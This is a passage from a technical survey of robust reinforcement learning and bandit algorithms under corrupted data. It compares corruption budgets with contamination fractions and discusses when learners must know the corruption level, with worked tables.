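The square root of ε comes from the regression step. Without full coverage, the regression method guarantees only that the squared error, averaged over the whole dataset, is of order ε. All of this error could fall on one pair. If that pair makes up a share ν of the records, its squared error can be as large as ε/ν, so the penalty has to be of order √(ε/ν). But for rewards between 0 and 1, the adversary can move the pair's average reward by at most ε/ν or 1, whichever is smaller. The table compares this limit with the penalty for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

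| Share ν of the records | Largest shift of the average | Penalty √(ε/ν) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.2 |

The penalty is therefore too cautious for well-covered pairs. A penalty of order ε/ν, used in earlier work on online learning, is accurate for those pairs but grows much faster as coverage gets worse. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three features and a million samples. They conclude that neither penalty is tight and that a guarantee of order ε probably requires a new penalty.

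### A corruption budget for recorded data

Ye and colleagues limit the total corruption in recorded data to a budget C over n episodes (ζ in their notation). Their guarantee is at least as good as those in the offline results above, which fit the common view that fractions suit recorded data.

Ye and colleagues, like He and colleagues in the online case, give less weight to observations the learner is uncertain about, so that no single false record can have much influence. An online learner can set each weight from the earlier observations, but in a fixed dataset each weight depends on all the others. Ye and colleagues therefore start with every weight at 1, compute how uncertain the learner is about each observation given the rest, and lower the weights accordingly. They repeat this until no weight changes by more than a factor of 2. This always ends because the weights never rise and cannot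 fall below a fixed positive level.

The learner then works backwards through the episode with weighted regression and a penalty for uncertainty. If the features are linear and the data cover all d directions about equally well, the suboptimality is at most of order

H√(d³/n) + dC/n

up to logarithmic factors. Ye and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve the corruption term in general. Their proof adapts the attack on the least-sampled pair. The corruption term does not exceed the order of the sampling error as long as C is at most about √n, or 100 for 10,000 episodes. Online regret has a similar threshold at √T.

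With the earlier conversion ε = C/(nH), the corruption term dC/n becomes dHε. This has the same form as the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, but the two papers scale rewards differently. Zhang and colleagues allow an average reward of up to 1 at every step, so an episode can be worth H, while Ye and colleagues limit the total reward of an episode to 1. A loss of dHε is therefore a larger share of the maximum episode reward in the setting of Ye and colleagues.

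A fair comparison depends on how much of the budget each false record uses. If the rewards in Ye and colleagues' setting are either 0 or 1/H, as in their lower-bound proof, a false reward uses only 1/H. Falsifying a share ε of all nH rewards then uses a budget of εn, and the corruption term is dε out of a maximum of 1, the same proportion as dHε out of H. But a false next state can make a worthless action appear to lead to the full reward of 1, which uses a whole unit of the budget. The table shows the results for 1,000 episodes of ten steps, 50 features and ε = 0.001, or ten false records, ignoring constants.

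| Result | Budget used | Loss | Most an episode can be worth | Loss as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, lower bound dHε | – | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |
| Ye and colleagues, ten rewards off by 0.1 each | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 5% |
| Ye and colleagues, ten records off by 1 each | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

The results of the two papers therefore agree for false rewards. For false transitions, the budget result is weaker by a factor of H, but Zhang and colleagues' upper bounds also exceed their lower bound by powers of H.

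The adversaries also act at different times. Zhang and colleagues' adversary alters a finished dataset, so each change affects one record. Ye and colleagues' adversary acts during data collection, after each action and before the data collector sees the result. For example, it might falsify a blood test at a patient's second visit, leading the doctor to prescribe a different drug. All of that patient's later records would differ from what they would have been, but they would still correctly describe what happened after each drug. Counting them as corrupted would exaggerate the corruption, so Ye and colleagues count only the error in the reward and next state at the step where the adversary intervened.

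A 2023 experiment tested a neural-network version of the weighted method on recorded data from three simulated robots, with random or adversarial changes to the rewards or the transitions. Its average score was about 2,210, compared with 1,080 for the same method without weights and just over 600 for two other methods. However, when the false rewards were random, one of the other methods did slightly better on one of the robots.

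### Why the two measures nearly agree on a fixed dataset

In online learning, a budget and a fraction differ in how they grow and in when the adversary can act. A fixed dataset removes both differences. The number of records never changes, so a budget of 10 over 1,000 episodes remains 1% of the number of episodes, whereas in an online run the same budget would matter less as the run continued. The learner also uses all the records at once, so it cannot discard a good action after an early burst of false rewards, before seeing the rest of the data.

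An adversary with an offline budget can choose where to attack, as can one under chosen-fraction contamination, and attacking the least-sampled pair works for both. An offline budget therefore resembles chosen-fraction contamination much more than Huber contamination.

The main remaining difference is how the two measures treat the size of each error, which matters here as it does online. A budget is better when many records may be slightly wrong, and a fraction is better when a few may be completely wrong.

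### Training by interaction

Some learners, such as robots trained before deployment, can interact with the environment but are judged only by the policy they finally return. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. The adversary watches every step and may arbitrarily replace the reward and the next state in at most a share ε of the K training episodes.

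The limit applies only at the end of training, so it is in effect a cap of C = εK on the number of corrupted episodes, and the adversary may corrupt the first εK in a row. In 2021, existing online algorithms for corrupted rewards and transitions had no guarantee when C grew in proportion to the number of episodes. Zhang and colleagues give a guarantee for this case that covers the policy their algorithm returns.

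They discount future rewards, so a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its size, where γ is a number below 1. If each step gives an average reward of at most 1, a policy is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). They prove that for any algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, the suboptimality is at least

ε/(2(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.5 out of a maximum of 100. The proof constructs two environments that have different best policies but that the adversary can make look the same. Unlike the offline bound, this bound does not depend on the number of features.

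A standard algorithm called natural policy gradient comes fairly close to this bound when the false rewards lie between 0 and 1. It repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Fit weights by least squares to predict the total future reward after each action.
3. Raise the probability of actions with high predictions and lower that of the others.

At the end, the algorithm randomly picks one of the policies it has used. Zhang and colleagues prove that the suboptimality is at most of order √ε, plus an error that shrinks with more episodes. False rewards add about ε to the average squared error of the predictions, and the loss in value grows with the square root of that error. The algorithm does not require ε as an input.

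The adversary raises this bound more by spreading the corruption over time than by concentrating it. If a share ε_t of the episodes in batch t is false, that batch adds about √ε_t to the total loss. Suppose there are 1,000 batches and the overall share ε is 0.01. Corrupting ten batches completely adds about 10 × 1 = 10, while corrupting 1% of every batch adds about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. An early burst of corruption, which is very harmful to elimination algorithms, is therefore a relatively weak attack here.

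Least squares fails if the false rewards are unbounded, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a filtering method called SEVER. After each fit, SEVER measures how strongly and in which direction each observation pulls the fitted weights. It finds the direction in which these pulls vary most, removes observations with extreme pulls in that direction, and fits again. The suboptimality is then at most of order ε^(1/4). The table compares the rates, ignoring all other factors.

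| ε | Lower bound, ε | Bounded false rewards, √ε | Unbounded false rewards, ε^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Both guarantees require that the learner can start episodes from a good range of states and actions, so it does not have to find the important ones itself. The bound for bounded rewards contains √(Aκε), where A is the number of actions and κ measures how well the starting points cover the states that the best policy visits. With five actions and starting points that match those states, κ can be 1, and √(Aκε) is about 0.22 for ε = 0.01. If there are ten states, the best policy stays in one of them, and the starting points are spread evenly over all 50 state-action pairs, then κ is 10 and the expression rises to 0.71. The number of pairs can therefore affect the bound, but a good choice of starting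 points avoids this.

For a learner that has to explore by itself, Zhang and colleagues prove only a bound of order d²ε^(1/7). When ε = 0.01, ε^(1/7) is 0.52 before multiplying by d². They left open whether a learner without good starting points can do much better.

A neural-network version of the filtered algorithm was tested in 2021 on six simulated robots, with the contamination fraction ε at 0.01. In the false episodes, the adversary reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. Under the most effective attack, the standard algorithm failed on all six robots, while the filtered version did about as well as on clean data. With a multiplier of 100, a simulated cheetah trained with the standard algorithm learned to run backwards. On a simulated humanoid, multipliers of up to 4 did the standard algorithm little harm, as the theory for bounded rewards predicts. The filter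 detected large false rewards more reliably than small ones.

### Q-learning with random contamination

The adversary in *Robust Policy Gradient* chooses which episodes to corrupt. In Maity and Mitra's work on Q-learning, each reward is instead false at random, independently of the others. Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate for each state-action pair and updates an estimate whenever it observes that pair. In their setting, a fixed policy generates the data as one long stream, so the learner cannot choose to visit rare pairs more often.

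The algorithm stores all the rewards for each state-action pair and uses their trimmed mean in place of the latest reward. It also discards any trimmed mean outside a plausible range. Trimmed means are occasionally far off, and a single extreme value could spread through the table because each entry depends on the values of the states that follow.

Let λ be the share of time the stream spends on the least-visited pair. Maity and Mitra's upper bound on the remaining error is of order σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)), while their lower bound is of order σ√ε/(1 − γ). With 50 equally common pairs, the upper bound is 50 times the lower one. This suggested that rare pairs might be as vulnerable to random contamination as to an adversary that chooses which records to falsify.

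Their later paper, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, removes the factor 1/λ and so matches the lower bound when only rewards are false. Its algorithm leaves the table unchanged while it collects a long batch of data, then computes robust averages for every pair and updates the whole table at once. The adversary decides what to insert but not when, so it cannot concentrate its false rewards on one pair. If ε is 0.01, about 1% of each pair's rewards are false, however rarely the pair appears.

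With 50 equally common pairs, γ = 0.9 and a permitted failure probability of 1%, the theorem's guarantee applies only after about 31 million steps of data.

The later algorithm also tolerates false observations of the next state. If these occur with probability ε_S, and false rewards with probability ε_R, the remaining error is of the order of the larger of

ε_S/(1 − γ)² and √ε_R/(1 − γ)

apart from factors for the size and spread of the rewards. False states contribute ε_S instead of its square root because the values in the table have a known range. But their effect grows faster with the time horizon. When both probabilities are 0.01, the two terms are equal at γ = 0.9, and at γ = 0.99 the term for false states is ten times as large. The paper does not prove that the term for false states is unavoidable.

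Maity and Mitra also explain that the remaining error disappears if true rewards have no noise. All true rewards for a given pair are then equal, and since fewer than half of the observations are false, the median equals that shared value once the pair has enough observations. This is consistent with the lower bound, which is proportional to σ and so is zero when there is no noise.

In simulations with 100 states, the batch algorithm's estimates stayed close to the correct values even when 20% of the rewards were false and enormous, although its theory requires ε to be below about 8%. Ordinary Q-learning failed with far fewer false rewards.

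### Corrupted human preferences

Sometimes a learner receives comparisons instead of numerical rewards. In the online version, called a duelling bandit, the learner picks two options in each round and finds out which one a person prefers.

Two papers on duelling bandits limit the total amount of corruption to C. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) proves a regret bound that grows more slowly than T whenever C does. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) proves that regret of order d√T is unavoidable on clean data, and that corruption adds a term of order dC. The proof for the dC term works like the one for linear bandits, except that the adversary uses coin tosses to answer comparisons involving the best action.

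Work on learning from recorded preferences limits corruption to a fraction of the data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) starts from a dataset of human comparisons between pairs of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a policy produces. An adversary corrupts a share ε of the pairs, for example by reversing the preference or altering the description of a trajectory. The method estimates a set of reward functions that could explain the data, then looks for a policy that does well even under a pessimistic choice from that set. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to several interacting agents. The attacker inspects the dataset and modifies up to a share ε of the samples, where ε is below one half.

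These four papers follow the usual division, but either measure would work for recorded preferences. A comparison has only two possible answers, so each reversed answer is a change of exactly 1. Reversing 100 of 10,000 answers is therefore both a budget of 100 and a fraction of 0.01, and the same budget cannot be spread over all the answers as smaller changes. The fraction is more general only because it also covers altered trajectories, which a count of reversed answers does not include.

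## Whether the learner must know the level of corruption

An algorithm is agnostic if it adapts to an unknown level of corruption. Some budget algorithms are agnostic and some are not, and the same is true of fraction algorithms. For example, BARBAR never uses the corruption budget C, while crUCB needs an upper bound on the contamination fraction ε.

| Problem | Source | Limit | Does the learner need the level? |
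|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit, adversary acts before the draw | Gupta and colleagues | Budget | No |
| Linear bandit, adversary sees the action | He and colleagues | Budget | Yes |
| The same, with randomly varying contexts | Bogunovic and colleagues | Budget | No |
| Offline learning, full coverage | Zhang and colleagues | Fraction | No |
| Offline learning, partial coverage | Zhang and colleagues | Fraction | Yes |
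| Policy gradient, good starting points | Zhang and colleagues | Fraction | No |
| Policy gradient, no such starting points | Zhang and colleagues | Fraction | The known bound assumes it |
| Ordinary bandit, trimmed means | Niss and Tewari | Fraction | An upper limit |

Most of this pattern depends on whether the adversary can falsify nearly all the evidence about some arm.

### When the adversary acts before the draw

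When the adversary must act before the learner draws an arm, as in BARBAR's setting, not knowing C increases regret only slightly. Wei and colleagues found a general way to convert an algorithm that needs to know C, and has regret of order √T + C, into one that does not, increasing the regret by a factor of only about log T. Liu and colleagues apply this conversion to their linear bandit algorithm, whose regret is of order d√T + √d × C when C is known. They add that a later version of the conversion also works when the true rewards are adversarial.

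The weighted regression algorithm of He and colleagues can use the same conversion only if the adversary chooses the corruption before seeing the learner's action. Otherwise, the algorithm needs the total corruption C or a guess at it. The algorithm and the unit of corruption are the same in both cases.

### The price of an unknown budget

Bogunovic and colleagues prove that not knowing the total corruption C worsens the regret bound a learner can guarantee when the adversary sees the chosen arm. To see why, suppose a learner with two arms guarantees a regret of at most R on clean data.

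1. Arm 1 always pays 1/2 and arm 2 always pays 0. Each play of arm 2 costs 1/2, so the learner plays it at most 2R times.
2. Now suppose arm 2 really pays 1, but the adversary changes its reward to 0 whenever the learner plays it. The learner observes the same rewards as before, so it again plays arm 2 at most 2R times.

In the second case, the adversary uses a budget of at most 2R, and the learner loses 1/2 each time it plays arm 1. With R = 2,000 and a million rounds, a budget of 4,000 is enough to cause regret of at least 498,000.

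A learner that knew C was 4,000 could play arm 2 slightly more than 8,000 times before giving up on it, so the 4,000 false zeros could not pull the arm's average below 1/2. These plays would add about 4,000 to the regret on clean data, twice the original guarantee, but they would prevent the much larger loss. An adversary that had to act before a random draw could not carry out this attack with so little corruption.

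The best possible worst-case regret on clean data is of order √T. An algorithm that comes close to this rate without being given the corruption budget C can have regret proportional to T once C reaches order √T, whereas an algorithm that is given C has sublinear regret whenever C grows more slowly than T.

When the corruption level C is below √T, the extra regret from not knowing it depends on the algorithm. Bogunovic and colleagues use elimination in epochs that double in length. Their regret bound has a corruption term of order d^1.5 × C when C is known, and an additional term of order C² when it is unknown. The version for unknown C replaces it with an allowance that starts at roughly √T/(d log T) and later halves each epoch.

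The C² term comes from an adversary that waits until the learner's allowance for corruption falls below C. Ignoring d and logarithms, the allowance in an epoch of length N is about T/N. If C is 100 and T is a million, the allowance falls below C when epochs reach a length of about 10,000. The adversary can then shift an average by 100/10,000 = 0.01, and the learner may drop the best arm in favour of one that is 0.01 worse. Over a million rounds, this adds 10,000 to the regret, which is C².

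He et al. instead replace C with a fixed guess. If the guess is at least C, the regret is of order d√T + d × guess. If C is larger, their theorem only bounds the regret by a multiple of T. The table gives the bounds for ten features and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Guess | Regret bound if C is at most the guess | Regret bound if C is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | no guarantee |
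| 1,000 (√T) | 20,000 | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | no guarantee |

Guessing that C is √T, which is 1,000 here, only doubles the clean bound from 10,000 to 20,000, and the new bound holds for any C up to 1,000. When C is 300, this is also less than the C² term, which is 90,000. Bogunovic and colleagues had left open how much of the extra loss was unavoidable for C between T^(1/4) and √T.

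A higher guess of the corruption level protects against more corruption but raises the regret bound even when the data are clean. Jiafan He and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If an algorithm's worst-case regret on clean data is R, then corruption of order R/d, where d is the feature dimension, can make its regret proportional to the number of rounds T.

Two algorithms from 2026 still need the total corruption C, or an upper bound on it, as input. When C is unknown, Tani and Futami use an upper bound, and the corruption term then grows with that bound instead of with C, although they describe their algorithm as requiring no prior knowledge of C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* assumes a known budget.

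### When every choice is informative

The attack on arm 2 works because a learner with low regret rarely plays an arm that looks bad. In some contextual problems, even a learner that always picks the action with the highest predicted reward keeps receiving information about all the weights. Bogunovic and colleagues study this greedy algorithm when small random changes to the contexts ensure that the chosen actions vary in every direction of feature space. Its regret is at most of order

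(√(dT) + C)/λ₀

up to logarithmic factors, where λ₀ measures how much the chosen actions vary in the direction where they vary least. The algorithm does not need C, even though the adversary sees each action before corrupting the reward.

After t rounds, the learner has collected at least about λ₀t information in every direction. Corruption can therefore shift its predictions by at most about C/(λ₀t), which sums to C log T/λ₀ over T rounds. The earlier proof that a learner must know C does not apply here, because that proof requires an arm about which the learner collects little data.

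In a simulation with 25 actions, an adversary with a budget of 50 reversed the sign of the expected rewards. After 5,000 rounds, the greedy algorithm's regret was still growing linearly without random changes to the contexts, but had nearly stopped growing with random changes of standard deviation 0.5. The algorithm also recovered from attacks in an experiment with film ratings, where the set of 30 films available changed at random each round. Bogunovic and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded there.

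### One dataset, two explanations

An offline learner cannot choose its data. Zhang and colleagues use a two-armed bandit to prove that without full coverage, no algorithm can do well on both clean and contaminated data unless it knows which it has.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records. Arm 1 has 500 of them, all with a reward of 1, and arm 2 has 9,500, with an average reward of 1/2. There are two possible explanations:

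1. The data are clean, and arm 1 always pays 1.
2. The contamination fraction is 0.05. Arm 1 always pays 0, and the adversary changed all 500 of its rewards to 1.

An algorithm that reliably finds the best arm on clean data must choose arm 1. In the second case, it then receives 0 instead of 1/2, so it loses 1/2. A larger dataset does not help. With a million records and 50,000 of arm 1, a fraction of 0.05 still allows the adversary to change all of them. (In the proof, the number of records for arm 1 is random, so the adversary can change all of them only in about half of the datasets.)

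A learner that knows ε can decide which mistake to guard against, though it still cannot tell which explanation is true. With ε at 0.05, the penalty √(ε/ν) in the offline algorithm of Zhang and colleagues is about 1 for arm 1 and 0.23 for arm 2, ignoring constants, so the learner chooses arm 2. If it knows that ε is 0, there is no penalty and it chooses arm 1. A learner that assumes an ε of 0.05 when the data are clean loses 1/2, but its guarantee allows a loss this large because the data cover arm 1 so poorly.

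The loss from wrongly trusting the data shrinks as arm 1's share of the records grows. In each row of the next table, the dataset has 10,000 records, arm 2 has a mean reward of 1/2, and the adversary may have changed 500 of arm 1's rewards from 0 to 1.

| Records of arm 1 | Observed average | True average if 500 are false | Loss from trusting the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
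| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

With 5,000 records of each arm, knowing ε no longer helps, because the penalty is the same for both.

The same argument holds when corruption is measured as a total budget C. Each false reward is off by 1, so the adversary in the first row uses a budget of 500. A learner that does not know whether C is 0 or 500 faces the same choice and can lose the same 1/2.

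### Why fresh pulls would settle it

Suppose the learner could discard the records and play each arm with probability 1/2 for 10,000 new rounds. It would get about 5,000 rewards from arm 1. If the adversary could again falsify 500 rewards of its choice, it could move arm 1's average by at most 0.1, so the average would be at least 0.9 if the arm's true reward is 1 and at most 0.1 if it is 0. Apart from sampling error, the adversary would have to falsify 2,500 rewards to make the two arms' averages equal. The learner could therefore choose the arm with the higher average and be right for any ε below 0.25, without knowing ε.

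Zhang and colleagues give this reason for the difference between online and offline learning, but fresh data help only if the learner collects enough of them from the arm in doubt. In the online attack on arm 2, the learner could have played that arm at any time, but its guarantee on clean data limited it to 4,000 plays in a million rounds. It therefore left arm 2 poorly covered, like the arm in the offline learner's dataset. Both impossibility proofs rely on a poorly covered arm, although one uses a corruption budget and the other a contamination fraction.

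### Fractions that the learner need not know

When the data have full coverage, the offline algorithm of Zhang and colleagues uses no penalty, so it needs to know ε only if its regression method does. But its error bound is proportional to ε/ξ, where ξ measures coverage, and in the two-arm dataset ξ is only 0.05. Because ε is also 0.05, the bound guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the impossibility proof. A learner that does not know ε needs coverage that is large compared with ε.

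Zhang and colleagues' work on policy gradient also fits this explanation. With good starting points, the algorithm's settings do not depend on ε. The learner is judged only by its final policy, so it can keep trying actions that look bad without being penalized. When the learner has to find the important states itself, the known bound assumes that it knows ε. Nobody has shown that it needs to, so this case is weaker evidence than the offline proof.

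The median-based elimination algorithm of Altschuler and colleagues samples all remaining arms equally and does not use ε to decide which arms to drop. The length of its initial exploration phase does depend on ε, so the learner may still need a rough upper limit on ε.

crUCB is harder to explain by coverage. It collects fresh data, and the limit on each arm's share of false rewards rules out a concentrated attack on a neglected arm. Yet Niss and Tewari need a trimming share α of at least ε. They call this a weak point and suggest that choosing α could require a separate study.

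The learner needs to know ε only for trimming, which is necessary only because false values can be unbounded. Clicks are bounded, so ordinary UCB can use plain averages, and its rule for choosing an arm does not contain ε. The earlier bound of about 1,400 lost clicks in the two-ad example with ε = 0.01 therefore also holds for a learner that does not know ε.

Even for crUCB, a rough value of α may be enough in practice. In Niss and Tewari's simulations, setting α too high or slightly too low made little difference, and assuming a small amount of contamination did little harm when there was none. A wrong value for σ, the spread of the rewards, mattered much more. This is plausible because the bonus for uncertainty is proportional to σ/(1 − 2α), so raising α from 0.05 to 0.10 increases it by only 12.5%, while doubling σ doubles it. The theorem is stricter, since it also requires α to be small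 compared with the gap.

An agnostic learner can choose well without knowing how much to trust its choice. Suppose Pat's salary survey shows one department's median 4,000 dollars above the next highest. If salaries in each department are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, random contamination at ε = 0.05 can create a false lead of at most about 2,600 dollars, so with enough answers the 4,000-dollar lead must be real. At ε = 0.1, a false lead can reach about 5,600 dollars, so the observed lead could be due to contamination. Pat would name the same department in both cases, but needs an upper bound on ε to know whether that answer is certain.
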